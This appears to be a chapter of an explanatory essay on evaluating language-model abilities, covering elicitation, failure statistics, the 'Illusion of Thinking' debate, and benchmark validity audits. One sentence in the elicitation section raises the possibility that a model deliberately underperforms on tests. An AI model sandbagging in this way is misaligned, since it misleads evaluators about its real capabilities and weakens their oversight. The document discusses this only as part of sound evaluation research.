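| The ability is present but does not show | A model fails until the prompt lets it write out its working | A change of conditions that brings success without supplying the answer |
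| A mathematical result excludes it | An output limit is shorter than the shortest correct answer | A proof, and a check that its assumptions hold for the system under test |

An overall score does not show whether a model's ability is partial or unreliable. Suppose a model attempts each of 100 problems ten times and gets 500 of the 1,000 attempts right. Its ability is partial if it solves 50 problems every time and the other 50 never, and unreliable if it solves every problem about half the time. A user who can recognise a right answer benefits from retrying when the model is unreliable, but when its ability is partial, retrying wastes money on the 50 problems it never solves.

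A model may fail to show an ability for different reasons. Some models correctly answer questions about another player's beliefs but play as if they had no such information. *Agentic Large Language Models* considers three explanations: the model lacks the capacity, it has the capacity but does not use it unprompted, or it represents the beliefs internally but the representation does not affect its choice of action. Models play better when the prompt explicitly asks about the other player, which supports the second explanation. Researchers could test the third by altering the represented belief during a game, such as the cooperative card game Hanabi, and checking whether the model's moves change.

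### No success in 300 attempts

Suppose a model fails all 300 attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that would make this chance exactly 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model fails all 300 independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is just under 1%. The true rate could therefore be 0.5%, which would produce 300 failures in a row about 22% of the time.

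| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 25 | 11% | 88% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Even a success rate of 0.5% could be enough for a hacker who needs one way into a server and can check each suggestion automatically. If she let the model try 1,000 times, she would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success.

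The calculation covers only the prompts and problems in the test. Three hundred attempts at one puzzle may all fail at the same difficult step, so they show little about other puzzles. An evaluator who wants to generalise should use many different problems and attempt each one several times. Even then, the bound does not apply to a better prompt.

### Searching for better conditions

Elicitation is the search for a better prompt, or for any other test conditions under which a model shows more of what it can do. A sensible search starts with reading the failed outputs. If the answers are cut off, the evaluator raises the length limit. If they are right but in the wrong format, she adds an example or has a person grade them. Then she can try including worked examples, allowing more intermediate steps, taking a vote over several attempts, and providing tools, as long as the tools don't do the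 part of the task she wants to measure.

An evaluator can also train the model further on similar problems, although this may teach the ability instead of revealing it. The number of examples helps her judge which happened, because a few dozen could teach a model the format of a chemistry exam but are very unlikely to teach it chemistry.

The size of the possible gain varies between models. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compares direct answers to logic puzzles with a procedure in which the model makes moves, checks the board for broken rules and corrects itself. The procedure raised scores by 4.8 to 30 percentage points, with the largest gains for models that did badly when they answered directly. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which was already strong, rose from 28.6% to 33.3% on the same 84 puzzles. Testing only direct answers would have most understated the abilities of the models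 that looked weakest.

Searching for a better prompt also creates false successes. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 problems, and the model's true accuracy is 10% with every prompt. There is a 70% chance that at least one prompt will score 18% or more by luck. She should choose the best prompt on one set of problems and report its score on another.

No number of failed prompts proves that the next one will fail, so an evaluator has to decide on practical grounds when to stop. She has a good case for stopping when several quite different approaches have brought no improvement on new problems and she has worked at least as hard as the people the claim concerns. An hour of testing may be enough to show what a teacher will get from a model, but it is not enough to show what a criminal group could get from it in six months. Her report should describe what she tried so that others can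 continue from there. Her attempts may also fail because the model deliberately underperforms.

### Obstacles and unfamiliar methods

A model may have an ability and still fail the test for it, just as a child may understand false beliefs but misunderstand the question about them. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) measured the same ability with more and less demanding methods. For example, producing an answer is more demanding than choosing between given answers. The more demanding methods gave lower scores, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

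This affects comparisons between small and large models. Suppose a small model knows the answers to 70% of the questions and a large one knows 80%, but the small model gets the answer format right only 40% of the time and the large one 95%. If knowledge and formatting are independent, the models will score 28% and 76%. Most of that 48-point gap would come from the difference in formatting, because their knowledge differs by only 10 points. The models of 2024 are out of date, but any new test can contain a similar obstacle.

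Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call the failure to notice such obstacles "auxiliary oversight". Evaluators know that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, and Millière and Rathkopf add that it can also be "wrong for the wrong reasons". They think the most direct way to find out whether an obstacle caused a failure is to look inside the model. But researchers sometimes decode a feature or circuit that contributes little to what the network does, so finding one does not prove that the model has a hidden ability.

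They also describe mechanistic chauvinism, which is denying that a model has an ability because it uses a method that people do not. Some small networks, for example, add clock numbers by turning them into rotations, and they get the right sums even though no child adds that way. An unfamiliar method counts against a model only if it fails on inputs that the claimed ability covers.

Comparisons with people can also go wrong by measuring other minds and machines against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls this "anthropofabulation", a term from the philosopher Cameron Buckner. A linguist makes this mistake by excusing people's grammatical slips as performance errors while demanding near-perfect accuracy from a network. As a remedy, some researchers want models and people to take identical tests, while others want tests adapted to how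 each of them works, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, question using benchmarks made for humans at all.

### What a proof can exclude

A proof can cover conditions that nobody has tried, which no experiment can do. In the late 1960s Minsky and Papert published a famous result about perceptrons, early neural networks. A perceptron with one layer and two inputs answers "yes" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > t$, where training sets the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the threshold $t$. It cannot compute "exclusive or", which is "yes" when exactly one input is 1. The four cases would require

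$$0 \le t, \qquad w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t.$$

The two middle conditions give $w_1 + w_2 > 2t$, and $2t$ is at least $t$ because $t$ is not negative. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training will help.

The theorem remains true, but adding a second layer removes the limitation it describes. AI researcher Lawrence Chan's June 2025 essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* places the theorem at the start of about 60 years of claims that neural networks have fundamental limits. The scope of a proof also matters for language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of successive computation steps per token. A proof that it cannot solve a problem within a single token does not show that it would fail after writing thousands of intermediate tokens.

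Some limits follow from arithmetic alone. A model that can write at most 64,000 tokens cannot write out a list that is 300,000 tokens long. Such a failure is not evidence about how well the model reasons, but this kind of limit played a part in the best-known recent dispute over what language models cannot do.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) reported that reasoning models fail completely once puzzles become complex enough. The group used puzzles because their difficulty can be increased gradually without changing the rules, and a simulator can check every move.

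| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ moves |
| Checkers Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue pieces on a line by sliding and jumping forward | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves |
| River Crossing | Take $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
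| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Depends on the arrangement |

Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each difficulty level, with up to 64,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as their reasoning versions or better. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better, until accuracy fell to about zero for both. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles approached that level of difficulty, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that current methods may face fundamental barriers to generalisable reasoning.

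Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, pointed out in *a knockout blow for llms* (Communications of the ACM) that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. He conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers for this reason. He thought the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching human-level general intelligence "truly remote".

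#### Impossible puzzles and long answers

The most damaging objection was that some of the original River Crossing puzzles have no solution. These puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat for three, so a score of zero on them is no evidence about any model. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed this out within days, as did Chan. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from their revised version, but noted that most of their models had already failed with three pairs.

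Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit, but a 13-disk solution exceeds it at about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the collapse had already begun at seven or eight disks, where listing the moves takes only 1,300 to 2,600 tokens.

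Models might also stop early for other reasons. When Chan repeated part of the experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full solution would take too many tokens on puzzles with nine or more disks. It gave the correct algorithm, then a wrong list of moves that it had not worked out. Chan thought that anyone who had read the outputs would have noticed this. His explanation would account for the models writing less on the largest puzzles, but it does not cover puzzles with eight disks.

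Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens but admitted he had run too few trials for proper statistics. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. They compared their own test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could give the answer.

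Lawsen's objection about the boat was correct. However, he credited Claude Opus with most of the writing and later explained that he had meant the comment as a joke, according to The Decoder, which noted its many mistakes. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used this against people who cited the comment as a refutation.

#### Collapse or accumulated mistakes

Shojaee and colleagues had a better answer to the objection that models fail on long puzzles because they run out of room. A model that had run out of room would have gone wrong at the end. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with about ten disks it came within the first 100 of roughly 1,000.

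However, a model can make early mistakes without a sudden loss of ability. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability 0.99 and never repairs a mistake. It will finish a solution of $m$ moves with probability $0.99^m$, which is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. The success rate seems to collapse as disks are added, even though the model is equally accurate at every move.

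To rule out chance, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero. It collapsed at eight disks, though it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with ordinary sampling, so random sampling was not the main cause of failure. This does not exclude a steady error rate, because a model can also make mistakes at temperature zero. Other results fit a steady rate less well, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten.

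#### The reruns

If models fail at the Tower of Hanoi only because the full solution is long, they should succeed when asked for a few moves at a time. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, restarting each time from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. There were only ten runs per size, and even ten failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, but performance should have recovered much more clearly if length were the only problem. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse. They struggled from four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without end. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make each move through a tool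 and see the new position, but its performance still collapsed at no larger a number of disks.

In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leave very few valid solutions, so the number of pairs had been a poor measure of difficulty.

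In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) then solved a far larger Tower of Hanoi with a much weaker model. GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model, made all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without a mistake. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to give only the next move and the resulting position. The program discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of every other.

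If each vote is right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, a lead of $k$ votes picks the right move with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong and a move needs a lead of three votes to be chosen, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a billion, and the whole solution should succeed about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the solution would have practically no chance of succeeding. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, and for this puzzle they nearly were. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong in both runs.

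Voting works less well when a model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this in Checkers Jumping, where OpenAI's o4-mini was almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. If a model is right on 40% of its votes, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it only 2% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé had the model plan eight moves ahead at steps where its votes disagreed, so that the consequences of a bad move could become apparent. o4-mini then solved puzzles with up to 13 pieces of each colour, whereas working one step at a time had failed beyond 11. Different models had trouble with largely different steps, which suggests that the puzzle itself was not the barrier.

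Together, the experiments support several separate claims:

| Reported failure | Best reading of the evidence |
|---|---|
| River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three | Impossible for any solver |
| Tower of Hanoi with 13 or more disks | Impossible within 64,000 tokens in the required format |
| Tower of Hanoi with about 8 to 12 disks | Unreliable execution, and some outputs that abandon the attempt |
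| Large Checkers Jumping puzzles | Partial ability, with consistent mistakes on particular steps |
| Generalisable reasoning | Not shown to be absent |

GPT-4.1 mini solved the 20-disk puzzle with a strategy from Meyerson and colleagues, whose program passed on each position and counted the votes. Their result shows that a system built on a language model can carry out a very long procedure, but not that a model can do it well in a single answer. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that newer frontier models without tools still collapsed on unfamiliar problems with long chains of steps, and that letting them write and run code largely prevented the collapse.

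*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) calls the result from Shojaee and colleagues an "agentic gap" instead of a cliff in reasoning. That name fits if the question is what people can do with a model that has tools. Shojaee and colleagues asked what the model can do without tools, and for that question their findings on the smaller puzzles still hold.

### Claims that expire

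A real limitation can disappear within about a year of researchers reporting it. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

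The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43. Errors affected 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. But even if the same share of Tier 4 was faulty and every faulty problem counted as a failure, errors would account for less than half of the failures in July 2025, so most of the change must come from better models and better test conditions. The early score was good evidence about the models of that summer, but not about what language models can ever do.

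Samuel Bowman warned about this kind of mistake in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). He thought some researchers were so eager to counter hype that they had begun to understate what language systems could do, for instance by citing the failures of old systems as if they described the best current ones. This could damage the researchers' credibility and leave people unprepared for the harm that more capable systems might do.

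Chan argued that a claim of a fundamental limit should rest on a proof that applies to real models or on a strong empirical trend. It should also explain why the limit matters despite everything that models already do well, and why researchers will not overcome it. He suggested some possible limits, such as worse performance over very long texts and general unreliability, but he was not sure that any of them would last.

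A model's defender can also explain away any failure by blaming the prompt, the format or the length limit, and if she never has to test these excuses, no result will count against the model. The rerun with Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how to test them. The model solved most of the River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, which supports the explanation that unsolvable puzzles caused the failures there. It still failed the Tower of Hanoi when asked for only a few moves at a time, which counts against the explanation that the answers were too long. Until someone runs such a test, an excuse is only a hypothesis, as is the claim that the model cannot reason.

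## What a benchmark score says about a capability

Claims that a model can reason usually rest on a benchmark score. Someone reads that a model scores 90% on school mathematics problems and concludes that it can reason mathematically. The score describes the model's answers to one set of questions. Inferring an ability that nobody can observe directly from those answers takes at least four steps, and each relies on an assumption that could be false.

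| Step | Assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to correct answers | The problems are solvable, and the marking accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones | Independent checks of the items, including those the model passed |
| From these problems to school mathematics | The items represent the whole domain | A description of the domain, and a random or planned selection from it |
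| From success to reasoning | A model has to reason in order to succeed | Altered problems that defeat shortcuts, separate tests of reading and arithmetic, and comparisons with other abilities |
| From the test to use | The ability also works outside the test | A comparison of scores with results in real work |

Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 problems and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. A model that never gives the key's wrong answers can score at most 95%. If it scores 90%, it has solved 900 of the 950 problems with correct answers in the key, or 94.7%, so the score understates how well it did. A score of 96% would be suspicious, because the model must have given the key's wrong answer on at least ten problems. It might have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, or seen the key during training.

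Statistics helps most with generalizing from these problems to the whole domain. If someone drew the 1,000 problems at random from all school mathematics, the usual 95% margin of error on a score of 90% would be about 1.9 percentage points. That margin means little if people chose the problems because they were easy to obtain. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, an exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score on AIME would not show how well a model handles larger numbers.

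The claim that a model can reason is harder to support. Word problems mix several skills, and a model may solve one by recalling a similar problem. Perturbation tests can expose some of these shortcuts, as the irrelevant clause about small kiwis did. Even a model that reasons well about tidy problems may be no help to a teacher looking for the mistake in a pupil's working, and the benchmark doesn't test this because it contains no pupils' work.

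Bean and colleagues apply a similar checklist to GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about treating the scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". The GSM8K paper attributes the benchmark's difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but does not measure how much each contributes.

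### Tests that reject correct work

A computer program is harder to check than the answer to a school problem. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired program, which it then changes. The change counts as correct if it passes a set of tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove faulty ones.

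Many faulty problems remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI selected because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description did not. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so it rejected any repair that did not use that name. In another 26, the tests checked for something the description did not mention. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

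The figure of 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems. OpenAI chose problems that a good model kept failing, where tests that reject correct work are most likely to turn up, and gave no figure for the other 362. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a model that was better at programming had almost no room to score higher.

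This way of choosing problems was also likely to miss the opposite fault, in which a test accepts an incomplete repair. Because o3 would probably have passed such a test every time, the problem would never have reached the reviewers.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter examined all 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task, then a researcher made the final judgement and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The other 445 tasks received no closer review, so the filter may have missed faults in them. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark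 was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

This time the reviewers did find tests that were too lenient. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the reviewing agents did so in 4.1%. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Even if they passed all 482 tasks that the engineers had not called broken, they must also have passed at least 105 broken ones. A model can pass a broken task because the test is lenient, because it guesses an unstated requirement, or because it has memorized the original repair. Some faults therefore lower a score while others raise it, and the total doesn't show which effect is larger.

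### What 445 benchmarks offer as evidence

These audits concern two benchmarks. Bean and colleagues studied how well benchmark makers in general support their claims. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then examined those papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, where its items came from, how it scored answers and what its makers claimed.

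| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Selects at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Uses error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Bean and colleagues classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested, and a definition that experts disagree about does little to settle what a benchmark measures. Reasoning, the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks, is an example, since one researcher may count a remembered solution method as reasoning while another does not. Most benchmarks also measured a mixture of abilities. The low share of random selection is less worrying because 55.2% of the benchmarks planned at least part of their selection to cover the domain, and a planned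 set of problems can reveal more than a random one, as Hooker argued about algorithms. The 12.3% of benchmarks that used only material that was easy to obtain are a greater concern.

Only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests, so most of these papers give no way to tell whether a small lead is real. If two models score 90% and 91% on separate random sets of 1,000 problems, the 95% margin on the difference is about 2.6 points, and the ranking could easily be an accident. (Using the same problems for both usually narrows the margin.)

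The review has weaknesses. Only 46 of the papers had two independent reviewers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. Finally, a benchmark may be good even if its makers offer no evidence for it, so the figures show how often readers have to take a benchmark's meaning on trust but don't measure how often that trust is misplaced.

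### Three accounts of construct validity

Construct validity is how well a score supports a claim about an ability. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s because they cannot directly observe traits such as intelligence or openness either. They disagree about what makes a test valid. Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of validity in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* and asks which suits language models.

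Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network" of lawful relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. Reasoning, for example, should correlate with working memory and have little to do with emotional intelligence. Researchers test these predictions by comparing scores on different tests. They have convergent evidence that a test measures reasoning if its scores rise with scores on tests of related abilities, and discriminant evidence if its scores do not rise with scores on tests of unrelated abilities.

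Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane shifted attention from the test to the conclusions people draw from it. They argued that anyone who interprets or uses a score has to state the argument that leads from the score to the conclusion and support each step. The four steps from 90% to mathematical reasoning are an argument of this kind. The same score could, for example, be valid for choosing which models to try out but invalid for deciding that a model can teach without supervision. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using a test as part of its validity.

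In 2004, Denny Borsboom and his co-authors gave a much stricter account, under which a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Scores that correlate with the right things or support useful decisions are not enough. On this account, the school mathematics benchmark measures mathematical reasoning only if the models have such an ability and those with more of it score higher because of it.

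Freiesleben argues for Cronbach and Meehl's account. He thinks Borsboom's account requires more than anyone can currently show about language models. Researchers who look inside models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning in general. He objects that Messick and Kane say too little about what the construct is. Someone can check every step of an argument about reasoning and still not know what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

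Freiesleben suggests that benchmark makers draw up a network before they write any questions, starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. This theory puts narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build and check a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into a score for each broad ability, and see whether the scores correlate as the theory predicts. A language model can take hundreds of tests, which is more than a human volunteer could sit.

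The most serious objection comes from Borsboom, who wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Two scores can rise together because something else raises both. Suppose that larger models do better on every test, and that size has a correlation of 0.8 with a reasoning test and 0.8 with a memory test. Even if the two tests have nothing else in common, their scores will correlate at

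$$0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64.$$

A researcher who expected reasoning to go with memory would take this as confirmation. Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, it should produce the predicted correlations, so finding them is at least necessary for showing that it exists. If there is none, the correlations still partly justify using psychological terms for models. This reply is fair if the researcher only wants to describe and predict what models do. But differences in model size would produce the same convergent evidence, so it matters a great deal whether the researcher can also find discriminant evidence, which requires tests on which a good reasoner does *not* do better.

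Researchers also risk never treating any result as evidence against the network. When correlations don't match the theory, either the benchmark or the theory may be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. This is sensible today, but if researchers always did it, they would keep a theory of human abilities no matter how the models performed.

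### Abilities or size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used scores from 591 models to try to sort benchmark tasks into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. They could not get an acceptable fit. A simpler description did fit, with a single general factor accounting for 65.6% of the variation in scores. This shows that the human network of abilities cannot simply be applied to existing benchmarks. It does not refute Freiesleben's proposal, because nobody designed those benchmarks to test the theory.

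Kearns suspected that this general factor was mostly size, and compared three ways of explaining scores. Psychologists use latent-factor models, in which a few hidden abilities produce the scores on many tasks:

$$\mathbf{x} = L\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{e}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ lists one language model's scores, $\mathbf{f}$ lists its abilities, $L$ specifies how strongly each task depends on each ability, and $\mathbf{e}$ contains the errors specific to each task, such as trouble with its answer format. This description does not include the number of weights in the model.

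Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict performance from size. For a multiple-choice task, the score $s$ of a model with $n$ weights follows an S-shaped curve:

$$s = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-\alpha(\log n-\beta)}}.$$

Guessing gives a score of $c$, which is 0.5 when there are two choices. The score is halfway between guessing and perfection when $\log n$ equals $\beta$, and $\alpha$ determines how steeply the curve rises. A newer version, called an observational scaling law, replaces the model's size with a few numbers that summarise its scores on other tasks. It has no separate term for errors peculiar to a task, so those errors get mixed into the estimates of ability.

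Kearns combined the two ideas, so that size influences the hidden abilities and the abilities produce the scores, with some error. The data came from a public leaderboard and covered 4,395 openly released models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark.

Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, ranging from 0.11 to 0.93. Once Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains only part of the agreement. Other differences between models, such as their training data or how much training they received, could also raise many scores at once.

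An ordinary latent-factor model found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns concludes that this factor is a stand-in for size and that including size shows it to be illusory, but the results support this less clearly than Kearns suggests. Size accounted for only 47% of the differences between models on the dominant factor. The factor also disappeared when Kearns replaced the straight-line relation between abilities and scores with an S-shaped one, without adding size. Three factors then accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation, so the number of important abilities depended on the shape of the curve Kearns chose.

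Kearns also tested how well each approach predicted new results. He hid one task at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the bottom 80% of scores on the hidden task to predict the top 20%.

| Prediction based on | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.56 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.47 |
| Combined model | 1.16 |

The combined model did better than the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of its average advantage came from a single task. Its advantage over size alone is more convincing because it did better on every task. A language model's results on other questions are a better guide than its size to how it will do on a new kind of question.

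Many of the models on such leaderboards are variants of one another, so Kearns's sample contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Ilić and Gignac cut their collection from 3,862 models to 591 partly for this reason, while Kearns dropped only models with missing results. Kearns also let the data determine the factors and interpreted them afterwards. One factor, for example, seemed to involve tasks with several steps of reasoning. A stronger test would predict such a group of tasks in advance and look for it in new data.

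A high score on the school mathematics benchmark may have little to do with mathematics in particular. If the models that do well on it also do well on tests of sarcasm and film recommendation, the score is evidence of some general strength, and a claim about mathematical reasoning needs more specific evidence.

### Different readings of the same answers

The evaluator's assumptions affect even a single test. In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jo and Wilson (2026) point out that anyone who reports average accuracy has already adopted a theory, which psychologists call classical test theory. It treats each answer as a noisy measurement of the same thing and counts every question equally.

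Item response theory takes the difficulty of the questions into account. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the difficulty of the question. Suppose a model gets 70% right on two tests. If every question on one test has a difficulty of 0, the model's estimated ability is about 0.85. If every question on the other has a difficulty of 1, the estimate is about 1.85. Jo and Wilson found a real case of this. A small Qwen model was equally accurate at recognising sarcasm and at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category, but its estimated ability was higher on the word task because those questions were harder.

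Other theories divide performance into skills, and the evaluator has to decide which questions need which skills. In one analysis, Jo and Wilson attributed poor film recommendations to poor social reasoning, because the analysis included no better explanation. When they added world knowledge as a separate skill, the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly, even though the models' answers were the same, because a lack of world knowledge could now explain some of the failures. Someone who analyses the mathematics benchmark must similarly decide whether to blame a wrong answer on reading, planning or arithmetic.

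Jo and Wilson also tested how the wording of questions affects accuracy. They gave seven small open models eight tasks, with 20 reworded versions of each question, and compared accuracy with that on the original questions. Rewording changed accuracy on a task by up to 15 points, and could help one model while hurting another. On a task about causation, a small Qwen model and a small Gemma model each beat a larger model from the same family on the original questions, but the larger models scored higher on average across the reworded versions.

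Stronger models showed a smaller effect. With five new versions of each question, the results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini changed by up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The tests covered only two tasks and no reasoning models, so the size of the effect in current models is an open question.

### What rankings are good for

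A defender of benchmarks can accept most of this and reply that benchmarks were never meant to measure reasoning in a philosopher's sense. Developers need to check quickly and inexpensively whether a change has helped, and laboratories need common tests to compare their models. Jo and Wilson acknowledge this view, on which some vagueness about what a benchmark measures is acceptable as long as its scores correlate with later performance.

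Common tests also make it harder to present results selectively. The leaderboard that Kearns used ran the same public software on every model submitted and did not let anyone change a result afterwards. If each company wrote its own mathematics exam, nobody could tell whether 92% on one exam was better than 88% on another.

Rankings can survive faults that ruin the absolute scores. Write each model's score as its true accuracy $\theta$ plus an error $\delta$ that comes from faulty items, wording and so on. The difference between models A and B is then

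$$s_A - s_B = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + (\delta_A - \delta_B).$$

If broken tests lower both models' scores by 16 points, two models that should score 86% and 76% will score 70% and 60%. Both scores are badly wrong, but the better model is still ahead by 10 points. The ranking is wrong only if the faults affect the models differently and the difference is larger than the true gap. This is more likely when the models are close, as the best ones often are.

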